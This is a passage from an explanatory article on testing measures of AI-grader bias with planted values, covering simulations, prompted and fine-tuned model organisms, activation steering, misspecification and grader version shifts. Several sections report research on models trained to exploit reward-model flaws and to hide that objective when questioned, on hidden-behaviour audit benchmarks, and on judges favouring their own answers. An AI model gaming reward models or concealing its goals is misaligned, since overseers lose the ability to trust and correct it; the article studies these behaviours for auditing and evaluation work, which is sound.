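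To find out which, the researchers replaced the networks' representations with artificial ones, which were lists of numbers. They wrote the word, class and interaction effects directly into these lists, added noise, and ran the same measure on them. They did this 252,000 times, varying the size of the effects, the number of words, the length of the lists, the number of occurrences and the amount of noise. The table shows some of the results for lists of at least 768 numbers, with 24 occurrences of each word in each class.

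| Planted interaction share | Median share returned | Middle 95% of runs | Runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.009 | 5% |
| 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.020 to 0.042 | 100% |
| 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.091 to 0.109 | 100% |
| 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.193 to 0.298 | 100% |
| 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.494 to 0.587 | 100% |
| 0.800 | 0.801 | 0.793 to 0.824 | 100% |

The measure flagged about 5% of the cases with no interaction, as it should. The rate was somewhat higher for some short lists, like those in the small networks, but never above 10% for the interaction. False alarms therefore can't explain a rate of 45%, and most of the interactions must have come from the networks themselves.

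ReLU units could do this by replacing negative numbers with zero. Adding −1 or 1 for the word to −1 or 1 for the class gives −2, 0, 0 and 2, which contains no interaction. Replacing −2 with zero gives 0, 0, 0 and 2, which does contain one. Without the second simulation, a researcher might have mistaken a real property of the networks for a fault in the measure. The same mistake could happen with an AI grader trained to favour long answers, if the training produced a stronger or weaker preference than intended.

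The measure was also robust to noise. When the variance between occurrences was fifty times the variance between words and classes, the false-alarm rate stayed at 6% and the median estimate for a planted share of 0.10 stayed at 0.10.

The medians were more accurate than some of the individual runs. With a planted share of 0.20, some runs returned almost 0.30, and most of the errors were overestimates. The simulations included no planted share between 0 and 0.03, so they don't show how well the measure detects very small interactions. This gap matters little for the final layers of the six real language models, where the interaction's share was between about 0.05 and 0.24, but it matters more for their first layers, where the share was below 0.01.

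Errors were also larger with fewer occurrences. When the planted interaction was zero, 5% of estimates were above 0.064 with 10 occurrences, 0.031 with 24 and 0.008 with 100. The real words typically had 15 to 19 occurrences in each class. However, these figures combine lists of all lengths, and the real models' lists had at least 768 numbers, which makes such large errors less likely than the figures suggest.

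A second measure in the same study did less well. It estimates overlap, or how far the word and class effects use the same directions in the representation. When the researchers planted an overlap, the measure detected it in only 9% of runs where the representation was a list of 8 numbers, 63% with 128 and 89% with 2,048. Finding no overlap in a small network is therefore weak evidence that there is none. The validation compares the measured overlap with what chance would produce, but not with the planted amount, so it tests whether the measure detects overlap, not how accurately it estimates the amount.

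### What each standard allows a researcher to claim

A measure can pass one standard and fail another, so "validated on simulated data" means little unless the researcher says which standard it met.

| Measure | Tells cases apart | Ranks them | Returns the right number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | Best from worst, at every distance | Yes, on the reported figures and apart from ties, if the distance is the same | Not tested |
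| Variation across rewordings | Yes, for averages of 200 tasks | Yes, for averages of 200 tasks | No, 5 to 14 times too small |
| Confidence gap | No | No | No |
| Interaction share | Yes, from 0.03 upwards | Yes, for medians | Yes, median within 0.01 |
| Overlap | In 9% to 89% of runs | Not tested | Not tested |

Suppose three graders have true severities of 1, 2 and 4 points. A measure that returns 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25 ranks them correctly, so a school could use it to choose the most lenient grader. But adding those numbers back to the students' marks would correct hardly any of the harshness. The measure also makes the gap between the second and third graders look half as large as the gap between the first and second, when it is really twice as large.

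An unbiased measure can still rank individual graders poorly. If single estimates of severity typically miss by 3 points, the measure will often put a grader with a severity of 1 above a grader with a severity of 2. A researcher who wants to rank graders should therefore simulate pairs of graders, with as much data as the real study will have, and count how often the measure puts them in the right order.

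A recovery test can meet the hardest standard without being the most demanding test. Houghton and colleagues built their artificial representations by adding up the same word, class and interaction effects that their measure separates, so their test mainly checked how well the measure worked with noisy and limited data. Bogdan's agent had to produce the signals through its own behaviour, with no formula linking them directly to the planted value. That made an accurate number harder to obtain, but it also meant the test could show that one of the three signals didn't work.

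## Can a language model itself carry a planted value?

Unlike most of the simulated graders described so far, which are formulas, a language model with a planted habit reads the answers. It may misjudge badly formatted essays or give nearly everything a 7 or an 8, so using it as a grader can test the measure against quirks the experimenter didn't anticipate.

The drawback is that the experimenter no longer knows the planted value by construction. A program that subtracts 2 marks has a severity of exactly 2, but a language model told to be strict might take off 1 mark or 10.

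| Way of planting | What the experimenter sets | What remains unknown | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | The size of the habit, in marks | Nothing | Never reads the answers |
| Instructions | The wording | How strongly the model follows it | Reads the answers, but the habit comes from the prompt |
| Training | The examples and the amount of training | How well the habit took hold, and what else changed | Probably the closest, since real models also get habits from training |
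| Changing the internals | The place and size of the change | The effect on behaviour | Reads the answers, but real habits don't arise this way |

A halfway option is to have an ordinary AI grader score the answers and then subtract 2 from every score. The grader's reading and random errors are real, and the added severity is exactly 2 except near the bottom of the scale, where scores can't drop that far. But like the chemist's spike, the severity is added late, after the grader has read the answers, so this method can't show how a measure performs when a habit affects the reading itself.

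### Instructions

Bloom is a tool from Anthropic that estimates how often a model shows a behaviour such as flattery. Language models invent scenarios, hold conversations with the model under test, and score each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. The result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

Nobody knows the true share for a real model, so in *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tried the tool on models with planted quirks. They wrote ten system prompts (standing instructions given to a model before a conversation starts), each describing a different quirk. They ran 50 conversations with the prompted model and 50 with the same model without the prompt, and repeated this three times. The models that held and scored the conversations did not see the instructions.

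Bloom separated the prompted model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks. In a chart in Anthropic's announcement, the ordinary model scored about 0% for deferring to users and the prompted one scored 43% to 45%. Bloom did not separate them on self-promotion, where the ordinary model scored about 65% and the prompted model about 57% when Bloom had example conversations to work from. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model did promote itself about as often as the prompted one.

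The ordinary model was therefore not a null grader for self-promotion. The same problem could easily arise with an AI grader told to favour long answers, because it may have favoured them already. The instruction adds to an existing preference of unknown strength, and if that preference is already strong, the instruction may not increase it much.

This experiment tests whether Bloom can detect a quirk, but not whether its numbers are accurate, because the prompts set no rate to compare them with. If the prompted model deferred to users in 88% of conversations and Bloom missed half the cases, Bloom would report 44% and still separate the two models easily. The size of the gap also depends on Bloom's settings, and the prompts give no way to tell which size is right. For a quirk called "increasing pep", the two models' scores differed by only about 1 point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 held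 the conversations, but by about 6 points when other models did.

Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 transcripts by hand. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with those from Claude Opus 4.1, the model they used as Bloom's judge. This supports the scoring step but gives little evidence about whether the scenarios bring out the behaviour as often as ordinary use would.

A set of prompts can also test ranking. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) describes giving one model five system prompts, chosen so that the five versions have a known order in theory, and checking whether a scoring rubric reproduces that order. If it does, that is good evidence for the rubric, but a wrong order is harder to interpret because the model may not have followed the prompts as intended.

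### An instruction has no known dose

An experiment with exam marking shows how little an instruction determines in advance. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had language models mark a 35-mark computer vision exam. Two people had marked each of the 570 students' work, and their totals differed by 2.61 marks on average.

In the neutral prompt, the researchers told the model that it was a strict but fair teaching assistant. In the "strict grader" version, they called it harsh, asked for the lowest defensible score on incomplete or faulty work, and added "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." They tried both prompts on 17 open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. With the strict version, 14 of the 17 missed the average human mark by at least 8 marks, which they treated as outside the usable range. Two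 of them averaged 0.00 out of 35, and another averaged 0.56.

The same strict preamble lowered marks by very different amounts on different models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B averaged 7.35 marks below the human graders under the neutral prompt and 20.28 below under the strict one, a drop of about 13 marks. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite averaged 1.78 below and 5.44 below, a drop of less than 4 marks. Habibullah and colleagues also trained five small open models on about 3,900 human-marked examples from two exams. After that, none of the three harsh preambles they tried changed any of these models' average error by more than 0.32 marks. An experimenter who relied on one of these preambles to make a trained model harsher would therefore have planted almost no harshness.

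The sentence forbidding partial credit was enough by itself to make two of three models stop grading. Mistral-Small-24B still failed to grade when the researchers replaced "harsh" with "fair" and kept the two sentences about withholding credit, so the word "harsh" wasn't the main cause.

The preamble often didn't plant severity. Of the 19 strict runs the researchers classified, nine lowered marks fairly uniformly, five gave zero to whole submissions, and five gave zero to one question while marking others. The researchers read the explanations that came with the zeros in two of these last five runs, and found that 20% in one run and 43% in the other listed partial credit that the score left out. A measure of severity would return a number for all of these graders. For a grader that gives everyone zero, the number would be about 26 marks, which is just the average human mark and doesn't measure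 how the grader treats good and bad work.

The researchers repeated the experiment on a machine learning exam with 1,038 students and about 65 marks. The strict preamble made ten of the 17 models less accurate and seven more accurate. Most of the models had marked this exam too generously under the neutral prompt, so marking more harshly brought some of them closer to the human marks. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much severity an instruction has planted.

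Instructions can still be useful if the experimenter measures their effect. If the same model scores the same answers with and without the preamble, the difference between the two average scores is the severity the preamble added on those answers. The experimenter can then test a more elaborate measure, such as one that has to work when every grader marks different answers, against that difference.

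### Training

Prompted habits can also appear in conversations where they aren't relevant. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted harmless quirks in models, such as a preference for Italian food, and measured how often they appeared in unrelated conversations. The rate reached 12.5% for prompted models, even after the researchers had revised the prompts, but never exceeded 1.0% for the trained models they reported.

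Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, changes the model itself, so the habit stays when the prompt changes. The experimenter chooses the examples but has to find out afterwards what the model learned from them.

Anthropic researchers checked this in some detail when they rebuilt a model with a hidden objective. The objective was to exploit the flaws of reward models, which are AI graders whose scores developers use to train other models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, started from Llama 3.3 70B and trained it in three stages:

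- They trained it on invented documents describing about 50 supposed flaws, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate.
- They showed it pairs of responses, one exploiting more of these flaws than the other, and trained it to prefer the first. This method is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO.
- They trained it not to reveal the objective when questioned.

The researchers left five of the flaws out of the second stage, then tested the model on those five and on five it had practised, with 100 prompts for each. After DPO, the model exploited both kinds more often. When they instead used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the high-scoring responses, it exploited the practised flaws more often but the other five less often than before. Both models would have passed a test on the practised flaws alone, although only the DPO model had learned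 something more general than how to exploit those flaws.

Other evidence for a general objective was weaker. The researchers put a news article in the prompt that described a new preference of reward models, then checked whether the model acted on it. Llama acted on the preference only slightly more than when the article attributed it to someone else, such as a mathematician, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In an earlier version of the experiment with a Claude Haiku model, training widened this difference by 11 percentage points.

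In the main check, the researchers judged the finished model with the same classification prompts they had used to choose the training examples. If the classifier misclassified some other pattern as exploitation, the model would have learned that pattern and still passed the check. The researchers also wrote the test questions to make each flaw very easy to exploit, so the resulting rates don't show how often the model would exploit these flaws in ordinary conversations.

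### Does training damage the model?

Training a habit into a model may also damage the model in other ways. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* compared several sets of models with planted habits to the models they were trained from. Almost all the trained models were clearly less consistent in their preferences, and they also followed instructions less well. Most still did well on a general knowledge test, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage.

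Some of the failures were easy to see in AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). An AuditBench model trained to defer to users produced its reasoning in the proper format only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original model. Arcadia Alignment also collected 18,584 responses from AuditBench models built on Qwen-14B, and 15.2% of those responses mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus, the names of a fictional AI system and laboratory in the training documents.

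In a sample of 300 of those responses, 41% had nothing to do with the question, and about half of these also described the model's hidden behaviour as an established fact. On these figures, roughly 3% of all responses revealed the behaviour in reply to an unrelated question. A reader of 100 responses would probably see about three, so the behaviour is much easier to detect than it would be in a model that had developed it by accident.

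An AuditBench researcher replied that the team had deliberately trained these models without reasoning, in a new format, which probably explains the reasoning failures. The main AuditBench results came from Llama models instead. Another commenter argued that most of the evidence was weak because, for example, a model trained to be poetic should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. But the commenter agreed that the planted behaviours were too conspicuous for a test of how well investigators find hidden ones. Given these replies, "fried" seems too strong as a general description, but neither reply explains the leaked names.

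Damage from training can skew a recovery test in either direction. If training makes an AI grader erratic, the extra random error makes a length bias harder to measure than it would be in a real grader. If training leaves obvious traces, a method may succeed by detecting those traces instead of the length bias.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, reviewed 11 earlier projects. All of them reported how often the model showed the planted behaviour, but none fully measured its general chat ability. When Wang and colleagues tested 80 released models, the models' chat scores were 86% of the original model's. The models scored only 47% on a test of whether their reasoning could pass for the original's. Retraining the same behaviours with DPO recovered much of the loss on both tests.

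Wang and colleagues also weakened planted behaviours by mixing the trained model with the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and q runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the fully trained one). The planted behaviour didn't change in proportion to q. One of the researchers' models was biased by patients' age when it answered medical questions. It gave the biased answer to 72% of the relevant questions at q = 1 and to about 75% at q = 0.8. The figure fell below the researchers' minimum only when q was 0.6 or less. Adjusting q is still useful, because it gives several strengths from one training run and lower values kept the model closer to the original. But an experimenter who treated q = 0.8 as 80% of the planted bias would wrongly conclude that an accurate measure was reading too high.

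Two models that show a behaviour equally often may not be equivalent. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted them until nearly all the versions showed it at a rate within 6 percentage points of a reference version's. Tools for detecting the quirk from a model's internals still did far better on some versions than on others. In an online summary of the paper, they say they suspect the versions also behave differently in ways that a single rate doesn't capture. One grader, for example, might add half a mark to every long answer, while another adds a full mark to half of them. The average bonus is the same, but a measure that assumes a constant bonus fits only the first grader.

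### Changing the internals

A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which turns lists of numbers, called activations, into new ones. Researchers can plant a habit by adding something to the activations while the model is working:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

Here α (alpha) is the strength. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a direction for a particular bias by comparing an AI grader's activations for the same answer with and without a misleading cue, such as a note that most reviewers had disliked it. Adding this direction made the grader score answers without the cue as if it were there. Subtracting it moved the scores of answers with the cue back towards normal.

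Any disturbance inside a model might change its scores, so Xu and colleagues also added random directions of the same size. These moved the scores about a tenth as much, which suggests that most of the effect came from the particular direction and not from general disruption. The researchers also rejected any strength at which fewer than 93% of the outputs were valid, or which disturbed the ranking of the answers more than a comparable change to the text did. The experimenter knows α exactly, but α is not expressed in marks, so the experimenter still has to measure how many marks it adds or removes.

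The right strength can also depend on what the experimenter measures. Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, used this technique to make simulated survey respondents feel grateful, and compared it with asking them to write about a grateful moment. Reported gratitude rose steadily with the strength and matched the effect of the writing task at about 2.7. On a related feeling, moral elevation, the steered respondents were close to the writing group at 1.8 and well above it at 2.5, so no single strength reproduced the writing task on both scales. At the highest strength, 3.9, only 72% of the replies were readable.

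Fan also ran the respondents at a strength of zero, with the writing task removed and no direction added. In a second experiment, about lacking control over events, removing the task alone raised reported fatigue as much as writing about a loss of control did. Without the zero condition, Fan would have attributed that increase to the added direction.

### Recovering known damage

Researchers can also plant a value by damaging the model. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, studied a model that names pictures, a standard task for people who have lost language abilities after a stroke. They chose one of the model's 40 layers and a share of the units in it, then multiplied each weight attached to those units by a random factor:

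damaged weight = original weight × (1 + ε)

ε (epsilon) is random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation between 1 and 2. With 11 shares and 11 noise levels per layer, this gave 4,840 kinds of damage. Each damaged model named 175 pictures, and the researchers trained a separate neural network to work back from its responses to the layer, the share and the noise level. They then tested this network on 726 kinds of damage that it had not seen in training.

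| Planted value | Recovery | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of units damaged | R² = 0.57 | 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average |
| Noise level | R² = 0.32 | Same |
| Exact layer | 14.8% correct | 2.5% by chance |
| Layer to within five | 77.6% correct | 27.5% by chance |

The method only partly recovered the strength of the damage, and it usually found the right region of the model but not the right layer. Some of this error was unavoidable, because in 440 of the 4,840 cases the share was 0%. The model was then intact, so no method could infer from its behaviour which layer and noise level the researchers had nominally chosen.

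Yang and colleagues then damaged fresh copies of the model using the estimated values. In 81.4% of cases, the new copy made a very similar pattern of errors. Identifying the exact layer made no significant difference to this rate. As with the learning rates above 0.5, different planted values can produce nearly the same behaviour, so reproducing a behaviour doesn't show that the estimates are right.

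The layer did matter somewhat. In a repeat with new random numbers, the success rate was 79.9% with the estimated values, 62.8% when the researchers replaced each estimated layer with a random one, and 42.4% when they kept the layer but replaced the estimated strength with the average.

They also ran the method on 278 stroke survivors, for whom there were no layers or noise levels to recover. The average estimated share of damage was 55% for people with Broca's aphasia, which severely limits speech, and 39% for people whose test results showed no aphasia. The order is sensible, but 39% is far above the zero expected from a null case.

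### Checks on a planted model

Neither the wording of a prompt nor the setting of a dial gives the planted value, so the experimenter has to measure the habit by a method other than the one under test. For length bias, the experimenter could compare each answer with a padded version. The method under test might be an easier one that uses ordinary answers of different lengths.

The independent measurement has its own random error, which a formula-based grader avoids. If it has a standard error of 0.1 marks and so does the measure under test, and the errors are independent, the gap between them has a standard error of

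√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14

A gap of up to about 0.28 marks would then not be evidence of a fault. Quadrupling the number of padded pairs halves the first error and reduces the standard error of the gap to 0.11. Most of the remaining error then comes from the measure under test.

The experimenter should also test several strengths, including zero, and compare the measure's result at each one with the independently measured value. Suppose the ordinary model already has a slight length bias, and five strength settings, starting at zero, produce real length bonuses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 marks per 100 words. A good measure should return those numbers, including the 0.1 at zero, even though they don't rise evenly with the setting.

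Finally, the planted grader should otherwise behave like the ordinary one. The experimenter can compare how much their scores vary when they re-mark an answer, how many of their replies are unreadable, how they rank answers of equal length, and their position bias. For a trained grader, a second model trained in the same way on examples without the habit is a useful control. If the independent measurement shows no length bias in this control but the measure under test gives 0.3 marks, the measure is probably responding to a side effect of the training.

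## What goes wrong when real graders differ from the simulated ones?

The match premise fails when the process assumed in a simulation or analysis differs from the process that produces the real data, which statisticians call misspecification. Under the strict definition in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025), a simulator is misspecified if no setting of its parameters would produce data with the same distribution as the real data. For example, a program that takes the same number of marks off every essay is misspecified for a teacher who is harsh only on long essays, whatever number the experimenter chooses.

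Any simulated grader simple enough to be useful differs from real graders to some degree. The difference is often harmless, but it is hard to tell when it isn't.

### Precise wrong answers

An analysis based on the wrong model still returns a number. As data accumulate, a standard Bayesian analysis converges on the pseudo-true value, Kelly and colleagues' term for the parameter value that brings the assumed model closest to the real process.

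*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) gives a simple case, which it takes from Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan. A machine turns effort into work with an efficiency of 0.65, but it loses a growing share of the work as the effort rises. The researcher's model leaves out the losses:

real output = 0.65 × effort ÷ (1 + 0.05 × effort)
assumed output = efficiency × effort

If the researcher fits the second formula to efforts up to 4, the best-fitting efficiency is about 0.57. Using only efforts between 0.2 and 1, where the losses are small, gives about 0.63. Taking more measurements reduces the random error around each figure but doesn't move either towards 0.65, so the researcher becomes more certain of a wrong answer.

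The stated uncertainty is unreliable too. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) points out that when the model is wrong, a 95% interval need not contain even the best-fitting value 95% of the time, let alone the true one.

A simulator can also fit the real data well and still give the wrong estimate of a grader's parameters. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) describes a simulator that adds a fixed offset to everything it produces. If a grading simulator sets the quality of every answer one point too high, a teacher's severity of 2 is estimated as 3, and simulated teachers with a severity of 3 reproduce the real scores perfectly. By the strict definition this simulator isn't misspecified, because one of its settings generates exactly the right data, even though that setting isn't the teacher's actual severity.

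Some measures are neural networks trained on simulated data to estimate parameters. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) notes that an ordinary Bayesian analysis with the wrong model still converges on the best-fitting value, which has a clear interpretation. A network may not, because it was trained only on scores that the simulator could produce.

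Kelly and colleagues review several remedies. One is to base the estimate on a summary of the data that the mismatch hardly affects. For example, if a few unreadable replies enter the data as zeros, the median difference between padded and unpadded answers will barely change. Another is to add parameters that can account for the mismatch, such as one that lets severity change with length. Both remedies require some idea of what the mismatch is.

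### When the effect varies

Suppose a researcher tests the paired measure of length bias on simulated graders that add 0.5 marks for padding to every answer, and the measure passes. The real grader adds 1 mark to weak answers and nothing to good ones. The measure averages over all the answers, so it returns

average bonus = share of weak answers × 1 + share of good answers × 0

| Weak answers in the set | Returned for the simulated grader | Returned for the real grader |
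|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If half the test answers are weak, the measure correctly returns an average bonus of 0.5 for that set. But this estimate would be wrong for a set in which 80% of the answers are weak, where the average bonus is 0.8. With the same noise as before, 200 pairs from the half-weak set give a 95% interval of about 0.29 to 0.71, and 20,000 pairs give 0.48 to 0.52. Neither interval contains 0.8, but the narrower one makes the larger study look more authoritative.

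Subtracting 0.5 from the score of every padded answer as a correction leaves weak answers half a mark too high and makes good answers, which were scored correctly before, half a mark too low. If two AI systems both pad their answers, and 80% of one system's answers are weak but only 20% of the other's, padding gives the worse system an advantage of 0.6 marks, which subtracting 0.5 from both systems' scores doesn't remove.

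An error that differs between groups can even reverse a result. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a new version of an AI system raises the true pass rate from 63% to 65%, but the AI grader recognises 3 percentage points fewer of the new version's good outputs. The grader's verdicts then show a fall of 0.25 points. These figures fit a grader that wrongly passes 10% of bad outputs and correctly passes 95% of the old version's good outputs, but only 92% of the new version's:

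old version: 0.95 × 63% + 0.10 × 37% = 63.55%
new version: 0.92 × 65% + 0.10 × 35% = 63.30%

A simulated grader with the same error rates for both versions could shrink the improvement but could not turn it into a decline.

Real AI graders seem to vary in this way. In Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian practice essays, AI graders scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points higher than the human scores on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Some of this gap is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that the human grader happened to score too low, and any other grader will tend to score those higher.

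To remove the illusion, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays in which two trained people had marked every essay. Sorting the essays by one person's marks and comparing the AI graders' marks with the other person's keeps the first person's chance errors out of the comparison. On two sets, all 11 AI graders were still relatively harsher on better essays. On the third set there was no such pattern, and on the fourth it was reversed. The effect is therefore real, but a researcher who measures it on one set of essays can't assume it will be the same on another.

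One remedy is to report the bonus separately for weak and good answers and weight the two figures by the mix of answers in actual use. In the padding example this gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which is correct. This works only if the bonus depends on quality. If the grader instead rewards padding in history essays but not in science reports, splitting the answers by quality won't help.

### Graders that change

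A simulated grader's severity stays the same until the experimenter changes it, but a company can replace a commercial AI grader at any time. Sunkavalli also measured the effect of such replacements in a study dated August 2026, having pre-registered the hypotheses and analysis. Besides the 219-point spread in severity among the 12 graders, Sunkavalli found a shift larger than chance would explain in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model.

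| Older and newer model | Change in average score (0 to 1,000 scale) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, its average would fall by about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores, even though the students wrote no worse. Nobody could have predicted the direction just from knowing that a model was newer, since two of the five changes were towards leniency.

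Severity also depended on the wording of the instructions. Sunkavalli had 11 of the graders mark essays again with a reworded scoring guide. Kendall's τ between the two severity orderings was 0.89 in Portuguese but only 0.56 in English, which means that about 3 of the 55 pairs of graders changed order in Portuguese and about 12 in English. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones also shifted severity, by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations depending on the grader. A severity estimate therefore describes a grader under particular instructions, which a grader simulated by a formula does not have.

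Asking the same grader again doesn't correct its bias. Sunkavalli found that the graders were already fairly consistent with themselves, and concluded that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Repetition does help with random error in single verdicts, which can be large. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning an unchanged comparison of two models changed 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts. The overall result moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points between reruns, because most of the changes cancelled out. Switching to a different grader moved it by up to four points.

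Sunkavalli tested two remedies. The first was to have each grader mark 100 essays with known human scores and then remove its average offset from later scores. For Nova Lite, this cut the share of essays that passed on the human scores but failed under the grader from 56% to 10%. It also raised the share that wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still wrongly passed or failed. The second was to re-mark the same 20 essays whenever a model changed. This detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift required about 100 essays.

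Subtracting an offset only helps if all the scores have shifted by a similar amount. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared older and newer versions of three open-weights models as graders of machine learning research proposals. They recommend recalibrating if the scores shifted uniformly, rescoring everything if the order of the proposals changed, and not using a grader that can no longer tell good work from bad.

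Mistral Small 3.2 was a grader of the last kind. It gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and 59% of the top 30% changed when it replaced version 3.1. A measure of severity would have missed this, because the average score had become only 0.45 standard deviations more lenient. The model failed only at turning its assessment of a proposal into a number. It still wrote explanations specific to each proposal, and when asked to list defects without giving a score, it listed more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. It also graded code without collapsing to a single score.

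In the Gemma pair, the newer version was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on a set that included specially chosen sound and flawed proposals. On a broader sample, the difference was only 0.11, its interval included zero, and its sign differed between stronger and weaker proposals. As in the padding example, a single number depended on which proposals were tested. Zhang and Yang suggest auditing a new version before it takes over, using about 200 gradings of the kind of work it will mark.

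Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, also found that, across four datasets, only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up gave a robust improvement over the model just before it. A measure that worked on an earlier version of a grader therefore needs new data from the current version, even if the measure hasn't changed.

### Three measures of self-preference

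Sometimes a single parameter can't describe a grader's behaviour because the behaviour has more than one reasonable definition. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, studied self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own answers. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then graded all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them, giving scores out of 5 and a ranking from best to worst. The researchers calculated:

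- the score bias, which is the score a model gave its own answer minus the average score the other seven gave that answer
- the win rate, which is the share of rival answers that it ranked below its own
- the rank bias, which is how many places higher it ranked its own answer than the other seven did

| Grader | Score bias | Win rate | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −0.75 | 93.7% | +2.22 |
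| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.32 | 89.5% | +2.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.02 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.64 | 30.2% | +0.73 |

GPT-5.6 Terra seemed to score its own answers harshly, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. Qwen 3.5 122B scored its own answers generously but ranked them below most of the others.

The score bias mixes self-preference with general severity. If a grader takes 1 mark off every answer and adds 0.25 to its own, its score bias is −0.75 even though it favours itself. The win rate also depends on the quality of the grader's own answers. Opus put its own answers above nearly all the others, but the other graders also ranked them first. Qwen scored its own answers generously, but they were weak enough to stay near the bottom.

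Ansari and colleagues prefer the rank bias because it compares rankings of the same answer and doesn't depend on how a grader uses the scale. It was positive for all eight models and averaged 1.22 places. But its maximum depends on where the other graders rank a model's answers. Their figures imply that the other graders placed Opus's answers about second on average, so Opus could gain only about one place, and it gained 0.97. Sol's answers averaged between fourth and fifth, which left room to gain more than three and a half places. Opus's smaller rank bias is therefore weak evidence that it favours itself less than Sol does.

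A recovery test can't show which of these measures to use, so the experimenter has to decide which quantity matters before planting a parameter. For the simulated grader that takes 1 mark off everything and adds 0.25 to its own answers, the score bias is −0.75. It fails the test if the planted parameter is the 0.25 bonus, but passes if the planted parameter is the difference between the grader's scores for its own answers and other graders' scores for them. Someone who wants to know whether a model's answers will clear a fixed pass mark may need the score bias, while someone choosing the best of eight answers needs to know about rankings.

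A rank bias might not be unfair, even if it is measured perfectly. A model may write answers that follow its own idea of good medicine, then give higher grades to any answer that fits that idea. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whether the other seven graders were more accurate.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result, in an experiment with no written answers. Ten models each picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then graded their own selections and one another's. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other grader rated them highly too. No preference for a model's own work remained after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the graders,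 and excluded two graders that gave almost everything the same scores. Self-preference in the medical study may therefore come from writing style, which a list of ingredients doesn't have, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest checking whether a grader responds to the intended quality: its verdict should change when a small edit alters that quality and stay the same when an edit leaves it alone. Agreement with existing labels is weaker evidence than it looks, because models that used only surface features reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels on five public datasets.

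### Faulty test materials

A recovery test with formula-based graders can't reveal that the answers are broken. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which three AI graders had to choose between a true and a false answer about a short text. The English pairs came from an existing benchmark, while DeepSeek's model, one of the three graders, was used separately to produce the Turkish ones. Another grader, GLM, had a selection accuracy of 96% in English but only 64% in Turkish.

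A controlled experiment suggested that the gap in GLM's Turkish accuracy depended on who wrote the items, because GLM's accuracy was 61% on DeepSeek's Turkish items but 100% on Gemini's. The gap had seemed reliable until then. It first appeared with 50 items and persisted with 500, where the 95% interval for Turkish accuracy was 60% to 68%. Ballı had also found a plausible explanation, which was that GLM had apparently been trained on little Turkish.

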